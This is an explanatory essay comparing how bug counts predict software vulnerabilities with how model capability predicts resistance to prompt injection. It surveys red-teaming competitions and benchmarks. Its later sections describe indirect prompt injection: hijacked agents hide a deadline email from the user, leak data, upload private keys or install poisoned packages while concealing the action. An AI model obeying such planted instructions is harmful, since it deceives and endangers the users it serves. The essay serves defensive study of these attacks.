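# Does general competence predict security? The evidence from software and from language models

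## What do competence and security mean for a program and for a language model?

Computer security concerns how systems behave when someone is trying to make them misbehave. Most work on software and AI aims instead at general competence, which is how well a system does its ordinary job when nobody is attacking it. If competence and security went together, a buyer could pick the program with the fewest faults, or the language model (an AI system that reads and writes text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) with the best test scores, and get the most secure one too. Researchers have looked for such a link in ordinary software for well over a decade, and more recently in language models.

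Two cases show why competence may not predict security. In the first, a file-sharing program lets owners save, open and share their documents, and it passes every test its developers wrote. But its permissions policy is open, so anyone with an account can read anyone else's files. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) uses an open permissions policy as its example of something that may work perfectly well for most users but that attackers would quickly exploit. In the second case, an email assistant that runs on a language model summarises a crowded inbox accurately every day. Then a message arrives with a line telling the assistant to leave a certain email out of the summary, and the assistant leaves it out. A test of how well it summarises ordinary mail would not have revealed this weakness.

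### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is a fault that makes software fail to do what it should. A vulnerability is a fault that lets someone break a system's security policy, the written or implied rules about who may do what. Camilo and colleagues describe ordinary bugs as wrong or insufficient functionality and vulnerabilities as "too much" of it. The file-sharing program does everything its owners want but also does something extra for strangers, so a tester who checks it against a list of required features will find nothing wrong.

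The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. A memory leak, where a program fails to release memory it has finished using, is a nuisance to ordinary users, but an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly may bring down the whole service. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, point out that software can be reliable without being secure, and vice versa.

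Most counts of vulnerabilities start from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that began in 1999 and that the MITRE corporation maintains with US government sponsorship. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) builds on that list and uses its definition. NVD's *Vulnerabilities* defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. The attacker can read secret data, make unauthorized changes, or stop the system from working.

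According to the NVD, whoever finds a flaw reports it to the CVE team or to one of the vendors and research groups that can issue identifiers. The recipient decides whether the flaw qualifies for the list and whether it needs one identifier or several. The published entry typically appears in the NVD within an hour. NVD staff then add a severity score, a type of weakness and the affected products, but only if the flaw is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, in software that federal agencies use, or in critical software.

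The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 48,150 CVEs in all of 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by the morning of November 14 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI, so the count reflects how hard people look as well as how many flaws exist.

To find out which parts of a program are weak, a researcher has to trace each entry in the national total back to the code. Camilo and colleagues did this for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They linked 703 CVE entries to the code reviews and recorded changes that fixed them, and so to the files developers had edited. For each of five releases, they labelled a file vulnerable if developers changed it to fix a vulnerability that became known in the following year. They labelled all other files "neutral", meaning only that nobody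 had yet reported a vulnerability there. Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar rule for Microsoft's Windows Vista, counting a component as vulnerable if Microsoft changed it in a security update after release.

### Agents and injected instructions

A language model that only answers questions can do limited damage. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a loop in which software sends the model a prompt, reads from its output which tool to call, runs the tool, and puts the result into the next prompt.

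That last step makes attacks possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as text, through the same channel. Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model, often someone who wants it to produce things its developer has ruled out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The victim is often the user, who may never see the planted text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and argued that applications of this kind "blur the line between data and instructions". Some official documents call the indirect form agent hijacking, including *Insights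 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* from CAISI, a centre within NIST.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario, built for a public hacking competition, that shows how such an attack works. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant calls its email tool, which returns several messages, including a notice about a contract deadline and what looks like a marketing email. The marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark the deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. A robust assistant treats those instructions as part of an email it has to describe, and reports the deadline. A hijacked assistant marks the notice as read and gives the user a summary that omits the deadline, leaving the user no reason to suspect anything.

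Attackers have tried this outside competitions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails containing both an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden text that could lead an assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an outsider's email could leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Copilot already had a filter meant to catch prompt injection.

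The usual measure of a model's weakness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A model with a low rate has high injection robustness. The rate depends on what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, usually after seeing how the agent had responded, and counting only submitted attempts would give a rate of 12.8%. Rates are therefore hard to compare across studies, but comparisons between models within one study are more reliable.

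### How each field measures competence

For software, the plainest measure of competence is the number of bugs. Camilo and colleagues counted, for each Chromium file, the bug reports from the year before a release that had led developers to change that file. Bug counts come late, though, after people have used or tested the code, so engineers also rely on properties they can measure earlier and that tend to go with bugs:

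- Size, usually in lines of code. Camilo and colleagues leave out comments and blank space.
- Complexity. The common version, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A routine that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each simple either-or decision adds 1.
- Churn, the number of lines that developers added, changed or deleted during a development cycle.
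- Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it both for blocks of instructions and for the jumps between blocks.

Size, complexity and churn are warning signs of low quality. Coverage shows how much of the code the tests run, which is not quite the same as how thoroughly they check it. The file-sharing program could reach 100% coverage and still let any user open any document, if the tests ran every line but never tried to open a stranger's document.

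Language models have no comparable list of bugs, so researchers use scores on general tests. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, hard enough that skilled people from other fields do poorly even with a search engine. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions across 14 subject areas, from law to engineering, with up to ten possible answers each. A capability score is a model's result on a test like these. Researchers also use task-completion tests for agents, in which the agent gets a job and a set of tools, and a checker looks at whether it finished the job. Dziemian and colleagues used GPQA Diamond when they compared capability with attack success. The score is only a stand-in for general competence, since answering hard chemistry questions differs from handling an inbox.

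If competence brings security, software files with more bugs should have more vulnerabilities, and language models with higher capability scores should have lower attack success rates. The expected correlation is therefore positive for software and negative for language models.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no consistent tendency in either direction. The ordinary coefficient, r, uses the measured values. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), ranks the items on each measure and compares only the ranks. It suits software data because a few files may have hundreds of bugs and would otherwise dominate the result.

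An invented example with five files shows the calculation. Rank 1 means the most bugs, or the most vulnerabilities.

| File | Rank by bugs | Rank by vulnerabilities | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items. With five files, this gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The two columns agree somewhat, but someone who used the bug ranking to find the most vulnerable file, C, would have opened A and then B first.

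A correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line guess from one measure accounts for 9% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the other, so reading it as "30% of the way" to a perfect match overstates it. If we rescale both measures to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best straight-line guess at one is r times the other. Multiplying a quantity by r multiplies its variance by r², so the guesses have a variance of 0.09 and the errors have the remaining 0.91. (For a rank correlation, the 9% refers to the variance of the ranks.) The typical error is only about 5% smaller than if we always guessed the mean, since the square root of 0.91 is about 0.95.

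If two measures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, and you pick two items at random, the one that scores higher on the first measure will also score higher on the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Researchers label these numbers differently. Zimmermann and colleagues call anything above 0.10 a small effect and anything above 0.30 a medium one. Camilo and colleagues use a scale on which everything up to 0.30 is "negligible". A correlation of 0.25 could therefore be called small or negligible, so the number is more informative than the label.

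Sample size also matters. A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as strong. When two quantities are unrelated, a sample of 13 still shows a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about three times in ten, but a sample of several thousand almost never does. A weak correlation across thousands of files can therefore be real but of little use for prediction, while one of the same size across 13 models may be due to chance.

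### Precision and recall

Correlation describes a tendency across a whole collection. A security team usually has a more practical need, which is to decide which files to inspect. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, of which 10 are vulnerable. That 1% is realistic: in the version of Chromium that Camilo and colleagues studied from February 2013, 0.98% of the files were vulnerable. A prediction tool flags 50 files, with this result:

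| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged files that are truly vulnerable, here 5 out of 50, or 10%. Recall is the share of vulnerable files that the tool flags, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The tool does much better than chance, since 50 files picked at random would contain an average of 0.5 vulnerable files. But the team will inspect nine non-vulnerable files for each vulnerable one it finds, and half of the vulnerable files will ship without being inspected.

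Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the target is this rare. The tool classifies 950 of the 1,000 files correctly, an accuracy of 95%. A tool that never flagged anything would find nothing, yet its accuracy would be 99%.

A more cautious tool might flag only three files and be right about two of them. Its precision would be 67%, but its recall would fall to 20% because it would miss eight vulnerable files. Zimmermann and colleagues note that, in practice, improving one measure tends to worsen the other. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file catches more vulnerable files but usually produces more false alarms.

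## Do bugs, size and complexity predict vulnerabilities in software?

In large programs, the parts with more code, more changes and more bugs tend to have more vulnerabilities. The tendency is usually weak, though, so a security team that relies on it will either miss most of the vulnerable code or inspect a lot of code that has no vulnerabilities. Most of the evidence comes from Windows and two browsers, Chrome and Firefox, because their developers keep records that let researchers trace a security fix to the code it changed.

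### Size, complexity and churn

Microsoft researchers had already used measures such as size, complexity and churn to predict ordinary bugs when Zimmermann and colleagues tried them on vulnerabilities in Windows Vista. Vista had more than 40 million lines of code, and by April 2009 the NVD listed only 66 vulnerabilities in it. The researchers worked with binaries, the compiled files that make up Windows, such as programs and shared libraries. They found a statistically significant rank correlation between the number of vulnerabilities in a binary and 30 different measures, including these:

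| Measure, for each binary | Rank correlation with vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Number of edits to the source code | 0.292 |
| Lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 0.276 |
| Engineers who edited it and later left Microsoft | 0.270 |
| Engineers who edited it and stayed | 0.261 |
| Churn | 0.254 |
| Test coverage, in blocks | 0.157 |

All 30 correlations were positive, but the highest accounts for less than 9% of the variance in the ranks. The researchers suggest that engineers who leave take their knowledge of the code with them, which makes later mistakes more likely. But the correlation for engineers who stayed was almost as high, so the number of people editing a binary may matter more than whether they leave. Testing does not create vulnerabilities, so the positive correlation for test coverage may mean that Microsoft tested its larger or riskier binaries more.

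Measures of this kind can predict ordinary failures much better than vulnerabilities. *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* (Shin and Williams) describes an earlier study of Windows Server 2003, in which a model built from several churn measures predicted how many failures each module would have. The predicted and actual numbers had a rank correlation of 0.929. The Vista figures are for one measure at a time, so comparing them with this result overstates the difference between predicting failures and predicting vulnerabilities. Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that vulnerabilities are harder to predict than bugs.

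They also combined the Vista measures into models that classified binaries as vulnerable or not. They trained each model on two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. The best median precision was 0.667, but the best median recall was only about 0.2, so even the model with the highest recall typically missed about four out of five vulnerable binaries. Precision also varied widely between splits, from 0.167 to 1 for the churn model. The model that used only test coverage put every binary in the same class in all 100 splits, so it couldn't help anyone choose which binaries to inspect.

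The models were more useful for ranking binaries. The binary ranked most likely to be vulnerable was vulnerable 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the measures used, and 42% to 62% of the top ten were vulnerable. A team with time to check only a few binaries would have benefited from starting with the highest-ranked ones.

Binaries are hard to inspect because they are so large. Herzig and Murphy (2015), in *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models*, repeated the work on two Windows releases and got similar results for binaries, with precision of about 0.75 and recall of about 0.2. But binaries often exceeded a million lines of code, and Microsoft's engineers wanted predictions for individual source files. For files, precision fell below 0.5 and recall was below 0.2. Microsoft's product teams had adopted models that predict bugs but not ones that predict vulnerabilities.

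In other software, the correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities ranges from none to about as strong as in Vista. In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues found no link between the two in Mozilla, the project behind Firefox. Shin and Williams had earlier studied Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, and found a correlation of at most 0.3 across individual functions.

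Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied far more code in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They calculated 23 measures of complexity, memory handling and habits that programmers regard as bad style for each of 224,533 functions from 755 open-source projects. About 2.7% of the functions were vulnerable. The researchers trained a classifier on earlier code changes, tested it on later ones, and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. (Precision of 15% with recall of 30%, for example, gives an F1 of 20%.) The classifier scored 20%, against 4% for random guessing.

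The number of local variables in a function was enough on its own to reach more than 90% of the full classifier's score. Longer functions usually have more variables, so much of this result may reflect function size. Five language models that the researchers had trained to find vulnerabilities did no better than the classifier, and the best scored 21%. Those models are far weaker than the ones available in late 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how well current models find vulnerabilities. Their weakness doesn't affect the result for the simple measures.

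### Bug history

Camilo and colleagues tested whether a file's bugs before a Chromium release predicted vulnerabilities in the year after it. They compared 374,686 entries from Chromium's bug tracker, which also holds feature requests and other tasks, with the project's 703 vulnerabilities. They ran the test on five releases that came out about a year apart, from January 2010 to February 2014.

Vulnerable files had more past bugs than neutral files, on average. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The d was 0.74 for the first release, 0.57 for the second, and between 0.29 and 0.39 for the last three. If bug counts followed bell curves, a random vulnerable file would have had more past bugs than a random neutral file about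 70% of the time in the first release, but about 60% of the time in the last three.

Part of that difference comes from file size, since a longer file has more room for both kinds of fault. The researchers therefore started with a model that used only lines of code, then added other information to see how much it helped. The last three columns below show the share of deviance explained, which is roughly the proportion by which the model reduces uncertainty about which files are vulnerable.

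| Chromium release | Cohen's d for bugs | Size alone | Size and all bugs | Size and past security bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.74 | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| 11.0 | 0.57 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 19.0 | 0.29 | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 27.0 | 0.36 | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| 35.0 | 0.39 | 3% | 3% | 9% |

After the first release, someone who already knew the size of a file learned almost nothing about its security from its bug count. Attackers can exploit some stability bugs, such as crashes, but when the researchers added these together with compatibility bugs and regressions (things that used to work and then broke), the improvement was still small.

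They then trained each model on one release and tested it on the next, using only information that a team would have had at the time. They measured how often the model ranked a random vulnerable file above a random neutral one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The model that used only size did so 66% to 71% of the time. Adding the bug count made little difference in three of the four tests and lowered the figure from 71% to 67% in the other. It raised recall in every test, for example from 0.35 to 0.54 on the last release, but also lowered precision each time.

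Camilo and colleagues also simulated a rushed security audit, with time to inspect only 20 files of at least 25 lines each. A team that chose the files with the most bugs per line would have found at best 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while the ideal 20 files contained about 12% on average. In each release, none of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line was among the 20 with the most bugs per line.

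Finding no files on both lists rules out a strong link between bugs and vulnerabilities, but not a weak one. Each release had thousands of files, so two unrelated lists of 20 would share, on average, only about 0.4 files across all five releases. Counting bugs per line also makes overlap less likely, because it stops favoring large files, which were more likely to be vulnerable. A link does appear with a longer list. In release 11.0, the buggiest 30% of files contained 60% of the vulnerabilities, twice the share expected in a random 30%.

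In a longer journal version of the study, Camilo and colleagues tested whether the link was stronger for more important vulnerabilities, which they ranked by standard severity scores and by the bounties paid for reporting them. Even for files with the most severe vulnerabilities, they found no strong correlation with the number of bugs. Accounting for developers' experience did not change their overall conclusion.

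### Evidence that bug predictors work

The Firefox study by Shin and Williams seems to contradict the idea that bugs and vulnerabilities occur in different files. Shin and Williams trained one model to identify files with bugs and another to identify files with vulnerabilities, using the same measures of complexity, churn and bug history in Firefox 2.0. If bugs and vulnerabilities do occur in different files, the bug model should be much worse than the vulnerability model at finding vulnerable files.

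Given these measures, training a model specifically on vulnerabilities added almost nothing. The bug model found 92% of the vulnerable files, with precision of 9%, and the vulnerability model found 84%, with precision of 12%. The results were even closer in a later version of the analysis, where both models found 83% of the vulnerable files, with precision of 11% for the bug model and 12% for the vulnerability model.

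The bug model achieved its 92% recall by flagging 33% of Firefox's files. It tended to flag long files, so a team would have to read 67% of the lines of code to check them all.

The precision was low mainly because vulnerable files were rare, as Shin and Williams showed. They took the task of predicting bugs, where precision had been 47%, and relabelled randomly chosen buggy files as clean until the number still labelled buggy was as low as the number of vulnerable files. Precision fell sharply, and the same measures then predicted vulnerabilities better than they predicted bugs.

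Other studies also give encouraging results. Shin and Williams describe a study that used ordinary failures to rank the components of a Cisco system by how likely they were to be vulnerable. The top 9% of the ranking contained 57% of the vulnerable components, though with many false positives. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel in Red Hat's operating system, in which files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability than other files.

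### How both sets of results can be true

The Firefox data contain the answer. Shin and Williams report how many of the 11,051 files had bugs, vulnerabilities, both or neither:

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had bugs | 294 | 1,967 | 2,261 |
| No known bugs | 69 | 8,721 | 8,790 |
| Total | 363 | 10,688 | 11,051 |

About 13% of the files with bugs were vulnerable, compared with 0.8% of the files without, so a file with bugs was about 17 times more likely to be vulnerable. Inspecting every file with bugs would have covered 81% of the vulnerable files, but 87% of the inspected files would have had no known vulnerability.

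Scoring each file as 1 or 0 for bugs and 1 or 0 for vulnerabilities gives a correlation of 0.28 in this table, almost the same as the best figures from Vista. The coefficient is low partly because there are six times as many buggy files as vulnerable ones. Even if all 363 vulnerable files had also had bugs, the correlation would have been only 0.36. When vulnerabilities are rare, buggy files can be much more likely than other files to be vulnerable even though the correlation is small, and using bugs to predict vulnerabilities can still produce many false alarms.

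Much of the remaining disagreement between the two studies may come from how the researchers trained their models, and not from a difference between Windows and Firefox. In the Vista study, a model flagged a binary only if it put the chance of a vulnerability at 50% or more. Few binaries are that risky, so the models flagged few and missed most of the vulnerable ones. Shin and Williams instead removed clean files from the training data until it had equal numbers of clean and vulnerable files. A model trained this way behaves as if vulnerabilities were common, so it flags many more files, with high recall and low precision.

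Camilo and colleagues left out every file that nobody had ever fixed for a bug or a vulnerability, on the grounds that there was no information about its quality. This removed 77% of the files in the last release. None of those files had a recorded bug or was vulnerable by the study's definition, so keeping them would have made bugs look like a better predictor of vulnerabilities. The Chromium result therefore covers only files that developers had already had to fix. Predicting which of these are vulnerable is harder than predicting which files in the whole program are, though it may be closer to what an experienced security team wants.

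Camilo and colleagues compared bugs from one year with vulnerabilities from the next. People reported the bugs and vulnerabilities in the Firefox table over much the same period, after the release of Firefox 2.0, so the overlap shows where the two occur together but not whether earlier bugs predict later vulnerabilities.

### Past vulnerabilities

In Chromium, past security bugs were the most useful measure to add to file size when predicting which files were vulnerable, and the advantage was clearest in the later releases. In tests on release 35.0, the model with past security bugs ranked a vulnerable file above a neutral one 75% of the time, compared with 67% for size alone. This does not support the idea that general competence brings security, because a record of security bugs is already evidence about security.

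Neuhaus and colleagues appear to disagree. They divided Mozilla into 10,452 components, each usually a source file and the header file that declares its contents. By January 2007, 424 components had needed at least one security fix. Of these, 292 had appeared in only one security advisory and 132 in two or more. The researchers took this as evidence against the common belief that components with past vulnerabilities will have more.

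Their own follow-up data support the belief. By late July 2007, Mozilla had made security fixes to 149 components, 81 of which had needed one before. About 19% of the 424 previously vulnerable components needed another fix, about 28 times the rate for the others (0.7%). Some of that difference may arise because people search more closely where somebody has already found a flaw. But the researchers are right that a team looking only at previously vulnerable components would have missed the other 68, nearly half of the total.

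### What the code does

The files that a Mozilla component imported did predict whether it had vulnerabilities. Programmers rarely write everything from scratch, so they import files that provide the services they need, and the list of imports gives a good idea of what a component is for. Of the 14 components that imported nsNodeUtils.h, for example, 13 had needed security fixes.

Neuhaus and colleagues trained one model on the imports of Mozilla's components and another on the functions those components called. The imports model found 45% of the vulnerable components. Of the components that the function-call model flagged, 70% were vulnerable, compared with 4% of all components. The researchers also used function calls to pick the 30 components likely to have the most vulnerabilities, and those 30 had 82% as many as the best possible 30. In the Chromium audit, the buggiest files had at best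 about an eighth as many vulnerabilities as the ideal list. The comparison is rough because the Chromium researchers predicted the following year's vulnerabilities, while the Mozilla researchers tested their model on other components from the same period.

Neuhaus and colleagues think some components are more vulnerable because their jobs are riskier, not because importing a file causes a vulnerability. A programmer who needs a service has little choice about importing it. The four components with the most advisories all dealt with JavaScript, which lets a browser run programs written by strangers. Such code has to confine programs that may be malicious, even if it has few ordinary bugs.

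The same approach worked for Windows Vista. The earlier models had used the number of other binaries that each binary depended on. When Zimmermann and colleagues gave a model the names of those binaries, median recall doubled to 0.40, while precision fell slightly to 0.60. They suggest that dependencies reveal what a binary does, which counts of lines or edits do not. Binaries that connect to the internet, for instance, may share certain dependencies and be more likely to have vulnerabilities.

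### Who can reach the code

Attackers can exploit a flaw only if they can get their own input to it. Two equally faulty routines can therefore carry very different risks if one handles files from the internet and the other runs only once, during installation. Security engineers call the parts of a system that untrusted input can reach its attack surface. Mapping the attack surface of something as large as Windows by hand takes a lot of expert time.

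*Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, by Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, uses crash reports to approximate the attack surface, the code that a user's input can reach. When a program crashes, the system can save a stack trace, a list of the functions that were in the middle of running. The researchers reasoned that if a user's activity led to the crash, a user's input can reach the code on the list. They collected traces from Windows 8 crashes, left out those caused by hardware failures, and counted every binary that appeared in a trace as part of the attack surface.

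The Windows binaries that appeared in crash traces made up 48.4% of the total and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, about 19 times as many per binary as the rest of Windows. Crashes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, were especially informative, because the binaries in their traces made up only 7.1% of the total but contained 40.6% of the vulnerabilities.

Half of Windows is still far too much to inspect, so this method is better at ruling out code than at finding flaws in the rest. When Theisen and colleagues trained prediction models only on code that appeared in the traces, recall for binaries rose from 0.07 to 0.10. For source files, recall rose from 0.02 to 0.05 and precision from 0.5 to 0.69. The models still missed at least nine out of ten vulnerable binaries and source files.

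Crash reports narrowed the search much further in Firefox. *Strengthening the Evidence that Attack Surfaces Can Be Approximated with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Krishna and Williams, 2015) found that the 8.4% of files named in crash reports contained 72.1% of the vulnerabilities. The paper also tested a model based on crash appearances, churn and the number of people who had edited each file. The model had a recall of 0.8 but a precision of 0.04, or 24 false alarms for every vulnerable file it found.

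Crash reports reflect ordinary failures as well as exposure. A binary may appear in many traces because outsiders can reach it, because people use it constantly, or because it is badly written. The Windows traces listed all the code running on the way to a crash, including code that was working properly, so they give some idea of the path that input takes. The Firefox records named only the top file in each trace, so the Firefox result may reflect where the program crashed more than what an attacker could reach. That would make it partly evidence that failures and vulnerabilities occur in the same files.

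## Are more capable language models harder to hijack with injected instructions?

On average, more capable language models are now slightly harder to hijack. But the link is about as weak as the one between bugs and vulnerabilities in software, and some very capable models are among the easiest to hijack. Who trained a model is often a better guide to how easily it can be hijacked than its capability score.

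### Early tests

The first tests suggested that larger models could be easier to hijack. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that ran in 2022 and 2023, rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning task, a model had to repeat sentences word for word, including some that contained an instruction. Larger models were sometimes more likely to follow the instruction instead of repeating it.

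Two later tests were closer to how people use assistants. BIPIA (2023) added malicious instructions to material that a model had to read for a user, such as an email. AgentDojo (2024) gave models simulated tools for jobs such as email and banking, and hid malicious instructions in what the tools returned. In both tests, stronger models were sometimes easier to hijack.

Weaker models may have seemed more secure because they couldn't carry out the injected instructions, not because they were better at recognising attacks. If an attacker tells an agent to transfer money and the agent can't use the banking tool, the attack fails and the agent looks secure. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an agent starts a malicious task but doesn't finish it, it's hard to tell whether the agent refused or failed.

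Since then, models have become much better at using tools, so fewer of them are protected by being unable to carry out injected instructions. Developers have also started working directly on defenses against injection. For example, the AI companies that took part in the 2026 competition described below received the attacks on their own models to help them improve robustness.

### Two public competitions

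The largest tests so far are competitions that pay members of the public for attacking agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent break the rules of one of 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical assistant that must not show one patient another patient's records. Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct injection in 5.7%.

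For a more even comparison between models, the researchers chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. They then compared each model's average attack success rate with its GPQA score. The paper's abstract reports "limited correlation" between robustness and capability, but the text concedes a "non-negligible negative correlation", which means that attacks tended to succeed less often on more capable models. The researchers play this down because of two pairs of models:

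- OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness.
- GPT-4.5 is about ten times larger than GPT-4o and scores better on capability tests, but it was not proportionally more robust.

These pairs show that capability isn't the only thing that matters, but they are weak evidence against a correlation. If capability and attack success both followed bell curves and had a correlation of −0.6, which is fairly strong, the more capable model would still be easier to attack in about 30% of pairs. Nineteen models make 171 pairs, so someone looking for exceptions would find about 50.

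The second competition, in 2026, focused on indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The 464 participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models drew 130 to 160 attackers, so differences in effort probably don't explain the ranking. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, who would usually know much less, because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

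Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the other criteria for a successful attack, such as hiding the action from the user, which gives the 8.5%. Opus and GPT-5 took the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts, and 24% to 46% of those met the other criteria. Most of their advantage over Gemini therefore came from taking the harmful action less often.

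Attack success and GPQA Diamond scores had a correlation of −0.31 across the 13 models. With so few models, a correlation that strong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Even if the figure is exactly right, the correlation is only about as strong as the strongest one for vulnerabilities in Windows Vista.

Dziemian and colleagues illustrate how weakly capability and resistance to attack are linked by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Part of this gap comes from a difference in the tests. Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the scenarios in which agents operate a computer through its screen, where Gemini had its worst results, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest attack success rate of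 any model, but by a much smaller margin.

### Longer jobs

In the 2026 competition, each agent had only one turn to respond. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs. It gave 19 models 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, which the agents carried out by typing commands into an isolated computer. It planted one of 56 malicious instructions where the agent was likely to find it, such as in a file name, a settings file or a program's output. The instructions told the agent to do things like upload a private key or install a poisoned software package.

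They measured success in two ways. A language model acting as judge read the record of each run and decided whether the injected text had influenced what the agent did. Automated checks looked for concrete evidence, such as stolen files or altered credentials. With no added defences, the average success rate was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks. These are some of the results:

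| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Hijacked (judge) | Hijacked (automated checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.5% | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

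GPT-5 was about three times as easy to hijack as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the requested work. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of runs under attack, so users would usually have had little reason to check what else it had done.

GPT-5.4 looks like a big improvement on GPT-5 according to the judge, but a much smaller one according to the automated checks. However, the judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that human readers labelled as hijacked, in a sample the researchers had weighted towards difficult cases. The researchers also warn against treating Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

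The judge's figures had a correlation of −0.28 with MMLU-Pro scores across the 16 models the researchers plotted, which did not include GPT-5 or GPT-5.4. This is close to the −0.31 from the 2026 competition, but exam scores are only a stand-in for how well an agent does its job.

The same study also measured what share of the ordinary tasks each model completed without any attack. In its published results, the correlation between that share and how often the judge classified the model as hijacked is only 0.07. With the automated checks, the correlation is 0.46, so models that completed more ordinary tasks also tended to carry out the attacker's task more often. With 18 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

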